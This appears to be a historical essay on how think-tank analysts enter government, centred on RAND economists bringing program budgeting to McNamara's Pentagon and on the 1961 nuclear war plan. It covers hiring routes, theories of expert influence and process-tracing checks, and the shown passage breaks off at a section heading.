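# From think tank to government: RAND's analysts in the 1960s Pentagon and AI researchers in the 2020s

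## How analysts move into government, and why their influence is hard to measure

A think tank studies public policy and offers its findings to policymakers. Some rely on government contracts, some on gifts from foundations and companies, and many on both. Their staff also take jobs in government. In 1961 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's new secretary of defense, brought analysts from the RAND Corporation into the Pentagon, including the economists Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven. In the 2020s researchers from think tanks, organisations concerned with AI risk, and AI companies took posts in the White House, federal agencies, and the British and American safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models.

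A personnel pipeline is a route by which people from one organisation or network keep arriving in government posts. It may also carry their ideas into government. Jason Matheny had led technology and national security policy in the Biden White House and was a year into running RAND when he spoke to Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. Asked what the job had taught him, he quoted the old line that "personnel is policy" and added that most of the variation in how a project turns out comes from the people on it. He may well be right, but an analyst's influence is hard to measure because officials often appoint people who already agree with them. A government's later actions can therefore match what an analyst once wrote even if the analyst changed nothing.

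### RAND and the outside adviser

RAND began as a way for the American air force to keep its wartime scientists. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* describes how Franklin Collbohm, an executive at Douglas Aircraft, took the plan to General Henry Arnold in September 1945, and how Arnold and General Curtis LeMay paid for it with $10 million in unspent war funds. Work started that December under a contract with Douglas. In 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

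The Air Force remained RAND's main funder, supplying 95% of its outside funding at the start and 68% in 1959, by Prasad and Schneider's figures. In return, RAND gave it advice, much of it in the form of systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole weapon systems or policies by what they cost and what they achieve. The advice was not always welcome. When the Air Force commissioned a study to show that the Navy's Polaris missiles were inferior to its own bombers, RAND found that the missiles were better. In terms that would also have fitted the 1950s, Matheny told Schneider that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results, though perhaps a third of the time RAND persuades the sponsor to ask a better question.

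Analysts who take government posts can help make decisions instead of only recommending them, but they are less independent than outside advisers because they answer to a boss.

### Six routes into a government post

Who the boss is, and who pays, depends on the route. The arrangements in the table are the usual American ones.

| Route | Who pays | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | The government | The president or the senior official who made the appointment, and who can end it |
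| Civil-service post | The government | A manager in the agency; the post normally survives a change of administration |
| Leave of absence | The government, while the home employer holds the old job open | The agency, as for any other appointee |
| Consultancy | The agency, by fee or daily rate; the main employer pays for the rest of the consultant's time | The agency sets the task; the consultant normally commands no staff |
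| IPA assignment | The agency, the home employer or both | The agency, on terms that a written agreement fixes |
| Privately funded fellowship | A foundation or other donor, usually through a nonprofit that runs the programme; sometimes the host agency | The host office |

Federal law forbids executive branch employees to take a salary from anyone but the government for their government work. The IPA assignment, a temporary federal post under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, is an exception. Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explained in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that the ban does not apply to assignees from nonprofits because the act itself authorises the home employer to pay some or all of their salary. A nonprofit can therefore lawfully use its donors' money to pay someone to do federal work.

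The current regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, allows assignments from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres, and nonprofits whose principal functions include providing advice, research or similar services to governments or universities. Commercial companies are not eligible, so an AI company cannot lend its staff this way. The person must have held a career position with the employer for at least 90 days. The agency, employer and assignee then sign an agreement covering duties, pay and supervision. The assignment can last up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. No central office has to approve it, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency.

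The agency can give the newcomer a temporary federal appointment or take them on detail, meaning the person remains employed by the home employer. As Cusick understood it, agencies almost always choose the detail. U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lets the agency repay the home employer for all, part or none of a detailee's salary. Under OPM's guidance, the assignee may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not rate, reward or discipline federal staff. A detailee also needs a waiver to take official action that would directly and predictably affect the home employer's finances. Either side can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the home employer, so a think tank keeps some hold on an analyst it lends.

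Fellowships overlap with this route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) lists the IPA alongside the Schedule A(r) fellowship, a hiring authority that lets an agency bring a fellow in as a temporary federal employee. In a typical programme, such as the Horizon fellowship for technology specialists, the organisers screen applicants and the host office then chooses from those who remain, so a fellow must satisfy two parties that may want different things.

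On all six routes, the office still chooses whether to take the analyst. Under OPM's guidance, management initiates even an IPA assignment, which can look like the think tank's initiative. But an office that would not have paid for a specialist may accept one if outside money covers the full cost, and the funder can then claim some influence over who works there.

### Five explanations for one match

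Suppose an analyst publishes a paper recommending a policy, joins a department, and two years later sees the department adopt that policy. At least five explanations fit these facts. The most obvious is influence through people, meaning that the policy would have been different if somebody else had held the post.

One obstacle to measuring influence is selection, since an official who already wants a policy can hire an analyst who will deliver it. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, a guide to testing whether ideas shape political decisions, describes this as a general problem. Anyone who delegates authority and has a choice of agents will look for agents who share their goals. The agent and the boss then want the same thing, so it is hard to tell whether the agent's convictions or the boss's wishes produced the decision. Jacobs's example is a sincerely conservative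 member of Congress who represents a conservative district and would vote the same way from either conviction or deference to voters. An adviser's memos, even sincere ones, are weak evidence of influence for the same reason.

Events or a wider consensus may have led everyone to the same view. A war, a crisis or a technical surprise can lead a dozen organisations to recommend the same thing within months, and the one with a former employee in the department will look prescient.

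A document might also have had the same influence if its author had never joined the government. RAND's 1954 study of strategic air bases, for example, found that American bombers on overseas bases were vulnerable to a surprise Soviet attack. LeMay, who commanded the bombers, resisted the conclusion. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, persisted and went over LeMay's head to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, all while working at RAND. According to Prasad and Schneider, the two officials eventually accepted the recommendations in full.

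Finally, the analyst may have supplied a justification for a decision others had already made. Jacobs notes that politicians gain by presenting their choices as good policy, both when they make them and later in their memoirs, and that they can pick whichever available idea supports a course they prefer for other reasons. Analysts have a motive to go along with this, because a think tank that can claim credit for a decision can use it to raise money.

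Contact between experts and officials does not prove that the experts influenced policy. Jacobs cites Alastair Iain Johnston's research on China's shift towards arms control. Johnston found that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes or in bilateral meetings and training programmes, much of it before the policy changed, but he concluded that the ideas they encountered there had not caused the change.

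An appointment can involve both selection and influence, and treating them as opposites causes much confusion. A minister may hire an economist for a general outlook, and the economist may then persuade the ministry to adopt a specific policy that the minister had never considered. The definition of influence also doesn't specify which "different person" to imagine in the post. If the minister had five equally willing economists to choose from, none of them individually made the difference. But the organisation that trained all five may have, because without it the minister would have had nobody to appoint.

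### Experts in office: Haas's theory

The main theory of how experts gain influence by holding office comes from the study of international relations. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. By his definition, members share values and principles, beliefs about what causes what in their field, and standards for judging whether a claim is valid. They also pursue a common policy project, presumably because they believe it will benefit people.

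In Haas's account, officials turn to specialists when they face a problem they do not understand, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. They first ask the specialists for information and then delegate responsibility to them. As members of this epistemic community consolidate power inside the bureaucracy, they build their view of the problem into its routines. Haas (2001) writes in *Policy Knowledge Epistemic Communities* that this depends on their ability to persuade others, consolidate influence in important institutions, and keep that influence over time.

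Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the theory to American specialists in nuclear arms control. He found several factions with common ground against their rivals, which suggests that a network's members need not agree on everything to count as an epistemic community. Haas reports that G. John Ikenberry, in work on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that the experts' agreement took effect only in areas well away from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, judged that the concept had developed little since 1992 and that most research had covered only groups of scientists, generally in single cases.

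Officials hire experts when they don't know what to do, but also when they know exactly what they want. In both cases, an outside observer sees a community of experts taking up posts and getting its way. Haas's theory applies to officials who don't know what to do, so anyone using it has to establish how uncertain the official was.

### Five checks

Political scientists approach such questions by process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case against dated evidence on each step from idea to decision. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses diagnostic evidence, which is often part of a sequence of events. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, discusses the standard names for tests of different strength. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable, though passing proves little. Smoking-gun evidence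 would be very surprising if the explanation were false, but its absence does little to weaken the explanation. Straw-in-the-wind evidence only slightly favours one side. Five checks of this kind, on timing, distinctiveness, drafting, comparison and departure, can help distinguish between the explanations for a match.

The timing check looks at what the decision-maker believed before the analyst arrived. Selection is the more likely explanation if the official was already arguing for the policy, while influence becomes more plausible if the official opposed it or had no view. Dates can also reveal that a justification was written after the event. Jacobs gives an example from British pensions. Before the decision of 1925, Conservative ministers first designed a scheme that would build up a fund. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they thought politicians could not be trusted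 to leave it alone, and nobody in office seems to have considered it again. Since the ministers had originally wanted a fund, the idea that prevailed was evidently not theirs. The check depends on a reliable record of earlier beliefs, and private papers are usually better for this than speeches, because officials have more reason to misrepresent their motives in public. Even a reliable record can leave the source of an idea unclear, because subordinates sometimes propose what they expect the boss to want.

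The second thing to establish is whether the idea was distinctive to the think tank. A general recommendation that half the field shared can match a policy by coincidence. A match on an odd numerical threshold, or on a definition found only in one organisation's papers, is much harder to explain as coincidence. Jacobs regards an earlier outside source for an idea as a hoop test in most cases, meaning that the claim of influence is usually weak without one. Passing the test does not show whether the person was needed or only the paper.

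Drafting records are evidence of influence if they show that an analyst worked on the text. Dated drafts, comments and covering memos can show who added a provision and who tried to remove it. But junior staff spend much of their time writing down what their superiors have decided, so authorship is the strongest evidence of influence when the draft contains something the superior did not previously want.

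The comparison check is to see what similar offices without such analysts did. If they adopted the same policy at about the same time, events or consensus will explain it. If they had read the same paper and did nothing, the paper alone was not enough. Haas proposed a version of this check, comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. The comparison can also be made within one institution. Jacobs describes Andrew Bennett's study of Soviet and Russian military interventions, which used the fact that the whole army had an interest in a larger role but only some of its members had served in Afghanistan. Veterans of that failure were among the fiercest uniformed opponents of the later war in Chechnya, so experience seems to have had an effect that institutional interest does not explain. The weakness of any comparison is that offices that hire analysts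 may already differ from other offices in the ways that led them to hire.

The last check, departure, asks whether the policy outlasted the person, and it is the easiest to misread. A policy that collapses when its author leaves probably depended on the author, but one that survives may have had broad support all along, or its author may have embedded it so well that nobody needs to defend it. Margaret Weir's comparison of Keynesian economics in the United States and Britain, which Jacobs also retells, shows how the route into government can affect how long a policy lasts. In the United States, where presidents fill many posts by appointment and turnover is high, Keynesians got in quickly in the 1930s but never gained a secure foothold, and commitment to their policies stayed unsteady. The British Treasury, with its career staff, kept Keynesians out until the Second World War forced it to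 admit them. The same rigidity then protected them, and their principles dominated British economic policy for about thirty years. The departure check should therefore take into account how the person entered government and whether their patron left on the same day.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why some of this evidence is worth much more than the rest. In the example, a department hires an analyst and then adopts a policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, influence and selection are the only possible explanations, and they are equally likely.

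The policy matches a paper from the analyst's think tank. If the analyst swayed the decision, such a match is very probable, say 0.9. But it is also probable under selection, say 0.7, because the chooser went looking for somebody who agreed. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(influence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

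So the match, for all that it looks like proof, moves the estimate from 50% to about 56%.

Then a draft turns up in which the analyst wrote a clause that the chooser had earlier rejected, and the final policy keeps it. Finds like this are uncommon even where influence is real, so give it a probability of 0.3. Under selection it should be rare, say 0.03, since the point of the appointment was to get someone who thought as the chooser did. Starting now from 0.5625, the unrounded result of the first step,

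P(influence) = (0.5625 × 0.3) / (0.5625 × 0.3 + 0.4375 × 0.03) ≈ 0.93

How much each piece of evidence changes the estimate depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 9 to 7 for the match and 10 to 1 for the clause. The draft is a smoking gun in the sense that Mahoney discusses, so its absence would be only weak evidence against influence. If a search of the same files had found no such clause, the estimate would have fallen only from 56% to about 48%.

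The result is only as reliable as its inputs. Someone who began by giving influence a one in ten chance would end at about 59% on the same two pieces of evidence. The figure of 0.03 is based on the assumption that choosers seldom change their minds unprompted. If a crisis in the meantime could have changed this chooser's mind, so that the clause had a probability of 0.15 without any influence from the analyst, the 93% would drop to 72%.

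## Program budgeting in McNamara's Pentagon

Alain Enthoven went to the Pentagon before McNamara did. He had joined RAND in 1956, and by 1959 he was frustrated that its studies led to no action he could see. He thought they were good studies of important problems, he recalled in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), but they seemed to be "ending up in the files." He complained to his immediate superior, Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department. Hitch suggested that he take a year's leave and get a job in the Pentagon to see the situation first hand. Enthoven started in the Defense Department's research and engineering office in May 1960, while Eisenhower was still president.

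Kennedy won the election that November and picked McNamara as secretary of defense. McNamara picked Hitch as comptroller, the official in charge of the department's budget. Hitch called Enthoven almost immediately to offer him a leading part in the management reforms he had in mind. Enthoven told the library's interviewer that Hitch had brought him into the department.

Hitch's choice of Enthoven was a clear case of selection, because he already knew how Enthoven thought. He had been Enthoven's boss, and Enthoven and Rowen had written about defense planning for economists in *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961) while both were at RAND. McNamara's choice of Hitch is harder to interpret.

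### Why McNamara chose Hitch

The earliest account of Hitch's hiring emphasizes his reputation. According to Time's *Brains Behind the Muscle* (1961), McNamara was looking for a comptroller, heard high officials praise Hitch, and hired him with the comment "Your dossier is the fullest." Hitch was 50, a former Rhodes Scholar who had been RAND's head economist since 1948. The article mentions his book of the previous year mainly to call it "brain-numbing". That book, Hitch and McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), treated military policy as a problem of allocating resources: how much the nation has, how much of that should go to security, and how efficiently the armed forces use their share.

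David Novick, a RAND analyst who had promoted program budgets since the early 1950s, gave writings like this a larger role. His *Origin and History of Program Budgeting* (1966) names two RAND documents from 1960, the Hitch and McKean book and a paper of his own, that came to the attention of people in the incoming administration, who generally agreed that the method might help with the military part of the federal budget. Novick does not say whether McNamara read either one. Elizabeth Popp Berman, a sociologist who has written a history of economic reasoning in Washington, also starts with the method. She said on the Niskanen Center's *Did economists move Democrats to the right?* (2022) that McNamara found out what the RAND economists had been doing and thought it would be great to scale it up, and that Hitch brought it to the Pentagon.

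If McNamara wanted the method and hired Hitch to get it, the book had influenced him before Hitch arrived, and another economist who had mastered it might have served as well. If he simply wanted the most highly recommended candidate, the method came in with Hitch, and another comptroller might have brought a different one. *Time*'s account is closest to the event, but one remark in a news magazine is thin evidence, and a full dossier on Hitch would presumably have included the book. Novick was speaking more than five years later, and he had written one of the two documents he credited. Hitch's reputation, which rested partly on the book, seems the likelier reason McNamara hired him.

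Sources also disagree about who proposed the reform. According to INFORMS's *Charles J. Hitch*, McNamara directed Hitch to produce a long-term budget organised by program. Enthoven (2019) writes in *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* that McNamara invited Hitch to carry out Hitch's own vision. Both could be true, since a new secretary might well order what his comptroller had just proposed.

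### A budget by expense and a budget by mission

Before 1961 the defence budget was mostly a list of what the department would pay for: personnel, operating costs, procurement, research and development. Time later reported that the three services divided the money among themselves and that each largely decided how to spend its share. Enthoven said nobody had broken the budget down by the major military missions and the forces that served them.

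A defence budget divided by type of expense doesn't show which forces or missions the money supports. For example, an imaginary country might divide a budget of $1,000 million into $300 million for personnel, $250 million for operations, $350 million for procurement and $100 million for research. Its defence minister can see that procurement costs the most, but not whether that money is buying bombers, tanks or transport ships, or how much the country spends in total on being able to respond to a nuclear attack.

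To build a program budget, the minister's staff draw up a list of missions. They then assign every dollar in the accounts to one mission, regardless of what the money buys or which service spends it.

| Mission ($ million) | Personnel | Operations | Procurement | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | 60 | 60 | 220 | 60 | 400 |
| Air defence of the homeland | 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 150 |
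| Ground and tactical air forces | 170 | 120 | 80 | 15 | 385 |
| Airlift and sealift | 20 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| Total | 300 | 250 | 350 | 100 | 1,000 |

The bottom row shows the old budget and the right-hand column shows the new one. Both cover the same money, but the new one lets the minister see that nuclear retaliation takes 40% of it and moving the army overseas takes 6.5%. Novick (1968), in *Long-Range Planning Through Program Budgeting*, wrote that the revolution was this regrouping by end product.

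Regrouping also puts weapons that do the same job under one heading, even if rival services own them. In 1961 the Navy gave the secretary a presentation on how many Polaris missile submarines to buy. Enthoven remembered it as a very neat analysis that started with the targets and used probabilities to work out the number of submarines. The Navy never mentioned the Air Force, which then commanded most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons.

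The next step is to extend the table over several years. Suppose the research money for nuclear retaliation includes $20 million to design a submarine. Building it will cost $120 million a year for the following two years, and running it will cost $15 million a year for the two years after that. An annual budget shows only the $20 million, while a five-year program budget shows the full $290 million commitment that the minister is deciding on.

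The next step is to compare alternatives, and this is where systems analysis enters. Suppose the same $290 million would buy either the submarine, with 20 missiles, or a bomber force with 40 weapons. Measured by weapons bought, the bombers are twice as good. But if a surprise attack would destroy 30 of the bombers' weapons on the ground and only 4 of the submarine's missiles, the bombers cost $29 million for each surviving weapon and the submarine about $18 million. The result depends on whether someone decides to count weapons bought or weapons that survive.

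Enthoven insisted that analysis aided judgment and could not replace it. He complained that under the old arrangement a secretary of defense had little information on which to base a judgment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended forces without saying what they would cost, while budget officials proposed spending totals without specifying the forces to be bought. The new staff worked out the cost of the Chiefs' forces, the forces that the budget would buy, and several possibilities in between. The gap between the Chiefs' recommendations and the budget could be large. In 1968 the Chiefs agreed on forces that would have cost $110 billion, when the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion the year before.

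RAND's *The world of program budgeting* (1966) adds one requirement, an information system that supplies the figures and lets managers check progress. Program budgeting took a good deal of work, especially since Congress still voted money by type of expense. The department had to translate its plans back into the old categories every year. Novick (1962), in *Program Budgeting*, observed that after two years the new process had affected financial management but left the traditional fiscal process relatively unchanged.

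### Eight years in RAND's files

Program budgeting was older than RAND. Novick traced it to the chemical company DuPont, which brought it to General Motors in the early 1920s. In 1959 Donaldson Brown, a retired General Motors finance chief, read Novick's proposals, found them familiar, and brought him a set of the company's budget procedures for 1924.

The federal government's first version of program budgeting dates from the Second World War, and Novick had worked on the controls that led to it. From late 1942 the War Production Board rationed steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian programs, planning sixteen quarters ahead. The board had learned that it could not give every aircraft priority over everything else. At some point, as Novick put it, roller bearings for the 2,000th B-17 bomber mattered less than roller bearings for the refrigerator in a municipal hospital.

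RAND completed its first weapon systems analysis in 1949 and soon wanted to compare the proposed B-47 and B-52 bombers with those already in service. The Air Force's accounts recorded equipment, construction and personnel but did not show what a bomber force cost as a whole. Several years of struggling with these figures led Novick to publish a proposal in 1953 for an Air Force program budget. He suggested that the method could extend to all military activities. The Air Force received the proposal with "something less than complete enthusiasm", though it never tried to stop RAND from publishing more.

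For eight years, the proposal was in print and its intended reader, the Air Force, had a copy. This is good evidence that the paper alone was not enough. It does not prove that the proposal needed a RAND economist in office, because the Air Force was also the wrong reader. A budget organized by mission makes an Air Force bomber compete for money with a Navy submarine, and the only person who clearly gains from that is the official who has to choose between them.

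In 1961 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had a comptroller, Charles Hitch, who knew program budgeting. Not all of Hitch's staff came from RAND. In a review of the new administration's first months, the U.S. Naval Institute (1961) noted the role of Hugh McCullough, who had led the management team that kept the Polaris project on its very tight schedule. On 7 August McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that the process Hitch had described to it two weeks earlier would for the first time give the secretary a financial system suited to the way he had to make decisions. The first program budget covered the fiscal year that began in July 1962.

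The system also shifted power to the secretary. It kept a running five-year record of the forces he had approved and their costs, and McNamara personally had to approve any addition, any deletion and any change above a set threshold. Each year he explained his main decisions to the president in Draft Presidential Memoranda, which set out the forces he recommended and why. Enthoven's analysts drafted many of them.

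Enthoven advanced as the method gained influence, becoming deputy comptroller for systems analysis in 1961 and a deputy assistant secretary in 1962. When Hitch left for the University of California in 1965, McNamara wanted the analysts to report directly to him, and President Johnson made Enthoven the first assistant secretary for systems analysis. By Enthoven's description, most of the office's work was more ordinary than its name suggested. It reviewed the services' stated needs, from divisions to missiles, for a secretary who otherwise heard mainly from advocates of particular programs.

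### What McNamara already wanted

McNamara was already familiar with the kind of quantitative work economists did. In 1943 he had joined the Army Air Forces as a statistical control officer, in a programme run with Harvard Business School to manage the logistics of the air war, and he later went to Ford with the programme's head, Charles "Tex" Thornton. *The Other Legacy of Robert McNamara* (Rej, 2016) quotes McNamara's belief that Kennedy knew he would bring "techniques of management from the business world" to the military.

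People called the young civilians around McNamara the "Whiz Kids," often as an insult. According to a Time article written when Enthoven was 31, the nickname had first belonged to McNamara and nine fellow officers who got Ford to hire them as a team after the war. Program budgeting might also have been familiar to McNamara. Novick writes that Detroit's carmakers always had one model year in production and five in planning, which is close to what Hitch set up for missiles and divisions.

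The secretary of defense was also gaining power before McNamara took office. The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 had given the secretary more authority over the services. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense* describes a steady growth of civilian control before 1961, which each secretary generally supported, though control over money grew less steadily. McNamara wanted to extend civilian control further. According to *Civilian Control*, he thought the president should have more say over national security policy and the military less, and Hitch recalled that McNamara had made clear from the beginning what kind of secretary he intended to be.

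RAND was not alone in complaining about the old budget. General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, had called for budgeting by function. In January 1960 a Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson began hearings on the inadequacy of the country's national security organisation, and Kennedy, as a candidate, had a committee under Senator Stuart Symington examine the Defense Department. Even without RAND, the incoming secretary would have heard from several sources that he should budget for the armed forces as a whole.

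Enthoven recalled that in 1961 he advised McNamara against requiring the department to show him every study it made. He feared that people would then press the authors to distort their results, putting an end to unbiased studies. McNamara overruled him, demanded all the studies, and told him that the staff's job was to review them and keep them honest. By 1968 Enthoven thought McNamara had been right. The story counts against the view that clever economists controlled McNamara, and it is more believable because it comes from the economist who lost the argument.

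Enthoven acknowledged that his power came from McNamara. If the services had believed that the new system was only his and Hitch's idea, he said, they would have gone straight to McNamara, and "it just wouldn't have worked."

Selection is therefore a strong explanation for the direction of the reform. McNamara wanted central control and quantitative comparison, and he chose people who would supply them. Neither Enthoven nor Novick describes him as resisting program budgeting until someone persuaded him. A different comptroller, perhaps a finance man from Ford, would probably have centralised the budget too.

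It is much less clear that a finance man from Ford would have designed the same system or had it working so soon. Enthoven thought the department could install the system in the early 1960s only because it had at least ten years of research at RAND and elsewhere to draw on. Hitch had led much of that research and knew who could do more of it. RAND's people therefore most plausibly influenced what form the system took and how soon it arrived.

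Not everyone from RAND would have pushed program budgeting as hard as Hitch did. His co-author, Roland McKean, soon lost some of his optimism about it. According to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), McKean and James Schlesinger warned in a paper of 1963–64 that the system could lend itself to centralised control, the suppression of alternatives, and the neglect of costs and uncertainties. If McNamara had hired McKean instead of Hitch, he might have got a looser system, although McKean's doubts came after he had seen this one in operation.

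The officers' objections were less academic. "These guys have never fired a shot in anger," one told *Time*. An Army planner was more resigned. He said you could no longer prove a point to the civilians by saying that you knew it as a professional military man, and "you've got to prove it now." The services began bringing in young, university-trained analysts of their own. Even generals unpersuaded by economics needed them, because the secretary had started asking questions that only analysts could answer.

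### Johnson's order to the civilian agencies

In August 1965 President Johnson announced that every federal department and agency would adopt the Pentagon's system. By then it was known as the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS) and had a reputation for success. Enthoven recalls that in 1966 the president also told the departments to set up offices modelled on Systems Analysis.

The order makes the civilian agencies a useful comparison with the Pentagon. They had the documents, the president's backing and training lectures. Novick's history of the method is the transcript of one such lecture, which he filmed in August 1966 for a federal training course. But most of the agencies lacked a leader like McNamara and an organization like RAND to recruit from.

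Enthoven believed the approach could work in most domestic agencies but doubted that anyone could extend it by fiat. He thought it needed time, very good people and an agency head who wanted it, and he took Johnson's order as "an expression of a goal and a hope". In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) cautioned that the Pentagon might be a rather inexact model for civilian programmes, where politics intruded more. Health and education departments also can't easily say what their missions are, which Novick considered one of the major problems.

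Some agencies did find capable analysts. Alice Rivlin, an economist, worked at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare from 1966 to 1969, rose to assistant secretary for planning and evaluation, and became an early advocate of systems analysis there, according to Brookings' *Systematic Thinking for Social Action*. But there were too few analysts like her. In *Program Analysis Revisited*, Novick (1971) called recruiting and training analysts the largest single problem in applying the method, and added that managers asked for analytical studies only in a crisis. In 1971 the White House budget office stopped requiring civilian agencies to submit the system's paperwork, and the government-wide experiment ended.

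The same instructions achieved far less in civilian agencies without trained analysts and committed chiefs than they did in the Pentagon, which supports the view that people mattered. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the analysts from that of the chiefs, because the Pentagon had both and many agencies had neither. The agencies' goals were also harder to measure, so some agencies might have failed even with Hitch in charge.

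### How the analysts multiplied

Berman thinks the failed system had a large effect anyway. In *Thinking Like an Economist* she traces what she calls the economic style of reasoning, the habits taught in introductory microeconomics, such as weighing costs against benefits, looking for trade-offs and incentives, and asking which option is most cost-effective. Johnson's order created demand for people who could reason this way. Universities set up schools of public policy to train them, and the graduates went to work in agencies' policy offices, in research organisations such as the Urban Institute, and later in the Congressional Budget Office, where they asked for more analysis of the same kind. According to the Jain Family Institute's summary of her argument, *Beth Popp Berman*, the new schools and institutes made the change hard to reverse.

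Henry Rowen, Enthoven's co-author in 1961, became RAND's president in 1967 and broadened its work to health, education and urban problems. In 1970 he led the creation of a graduate school at RAND that would award doctorates in policy analysis.

In this account, the pipeline and the institutions around it matter much more than the views of any one appointee. The account also helps explain why, as Berman finds, economists' influence grew after the requirement to prepare program budgets ended in 1971. If that influence had depended on the paperwork, it should have shrunk. The clean air and water laws of the early 1970s set absolute goals and deliberately ignored cost, partly because their supporters feared that attention to cost would help industry capture the regulators. The centrepiece of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act was an economist's solution, a market in permits to emit the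 pollution that causes acid rain.

Much else changed in the twenty years between the two laws. Berman concedes that governments in many countries would have moved towards formal and quantitative methods regardless of what happened at RAND, but she thinks the movement in the United States was distinctive because it centred on economics. An administration can also employ many economists without their changing its policies. Berman says that President Reagan tended to support economic analysis when it matched his existing preferences and to reject it when it didn't.

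### The Pentagon after McNamara

McNamara left the Pentagon in early 1968 and Enthoven in January 1969. A month before leaving, Enthoven told an interviewer that a hostile secretary could no doubt destroy systems analysis, but that this would be "almost suicidal", because a clear grasp of the facts was a secretary's only effective defence in politics. He expected later secretaries to take systems analysis for granted.

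He was half right. In *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, published in American Heritage in the mid-1980s, he recalled that Nixon had come in promising to "root out the whiz-kid approach". Nixon's first secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, kept the office but told it to evaluate the services' proposals and stop developing its own. The budget system and the five-year plan stayed. Any secretary could use a budget that showed what each mission cost, but independent analysts were useful only to a secretary willing to quarrel with the services.

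Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith published the insiders' account, *How Much Is Enough?*, in 1971. One chapter is titled "Why independent analysts?" They answered that the department most needed a body of people outside the professional military who could weigh military decisions against cost. The book is indispensable on what the analysts thought they were doing. As evidence of their influence, it needs the caution due to any memoir, because Enthoven and Smith were defending their own record against an administration that had promised to undo it. By the 1980s Enthoven was more pessimistic about the politics. He said that no powerful interest group favoured cost-effectiveness in defence, and that independent evaluation would work only under a secretary who "wants it and believes in it".

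The office has survived under other names and is now called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation. The system has gained a fourth stage, execution, and is now called PPBE. Congress set up a commission to reform it, and in research for that commission, RAND's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution in Comparative Organizations* found that other federal agencies had looked to PPBE as a model for their own systems. In March 2024 the commission recommended that the Pentagon replace PPBE with a new process, the Defense Resourcing System.

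## RAND analysts and the nuclear war plan, 1961 to 1964

McNamara could reorganise the defence budget, but the military wrote the plan for nuclear war. The planners worked under General Thomas Power, commander of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), at its headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. SAC operated the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. In 1961 three men from RAND, William Kaufmann, Henry Rowen and Daniel Ellsberg, helped McNamara try to change the plan. They and their opponents left dated papers at most stages, which show how much of what the analysts asked for became orders to the forces.

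### The first unified war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, combined the nuclear strikes of the Air Force, the Navy and the overseas commands into one attack. The planners finished the first version, SIOP-62, in December 1960, and it took effect on 1 April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the plan as essentially a massive nuclear strike.

Eisenhower had approved the plan's target system in February 1960, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961). The planners called it the "optimum mix" because it put military targets and cities on one list. Burr's *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (2007) counts 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. The plan had 16 options, which differed only in how much warning the forces had. The first launched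 the alert force at once, and the last allowed 28 hours to launch everything. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also estimates 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

A reliability rule made the plan more destructive. It required at least a 75% chance that a weapon would reach each target, and the planners averaged 85%. If each bomber has an even chance of getting through, two bombers give a 1 − 0.5² = 75% chance that at least one arrives, and three give 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Going from 75% to 85% therefore takes a third bomber for every target, and the target is hit more than once whenever more than one gets through. In late April 1961 the alert force had 1,706 weapons for 725 aiming points.

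Some of the plan's early critics were inside the government. The *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), a top-secret account by Strategic Air Command's own historians, records that Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought the damage requirements might lead to overkill. He also questioned why the first strike needed the follow-on forces when the alert force alone would do such extensive damage. The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders complained that the planners left fire and radiation out of their damage estimates and so assigned more weapons than necessary.

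### What counterforce offered instead

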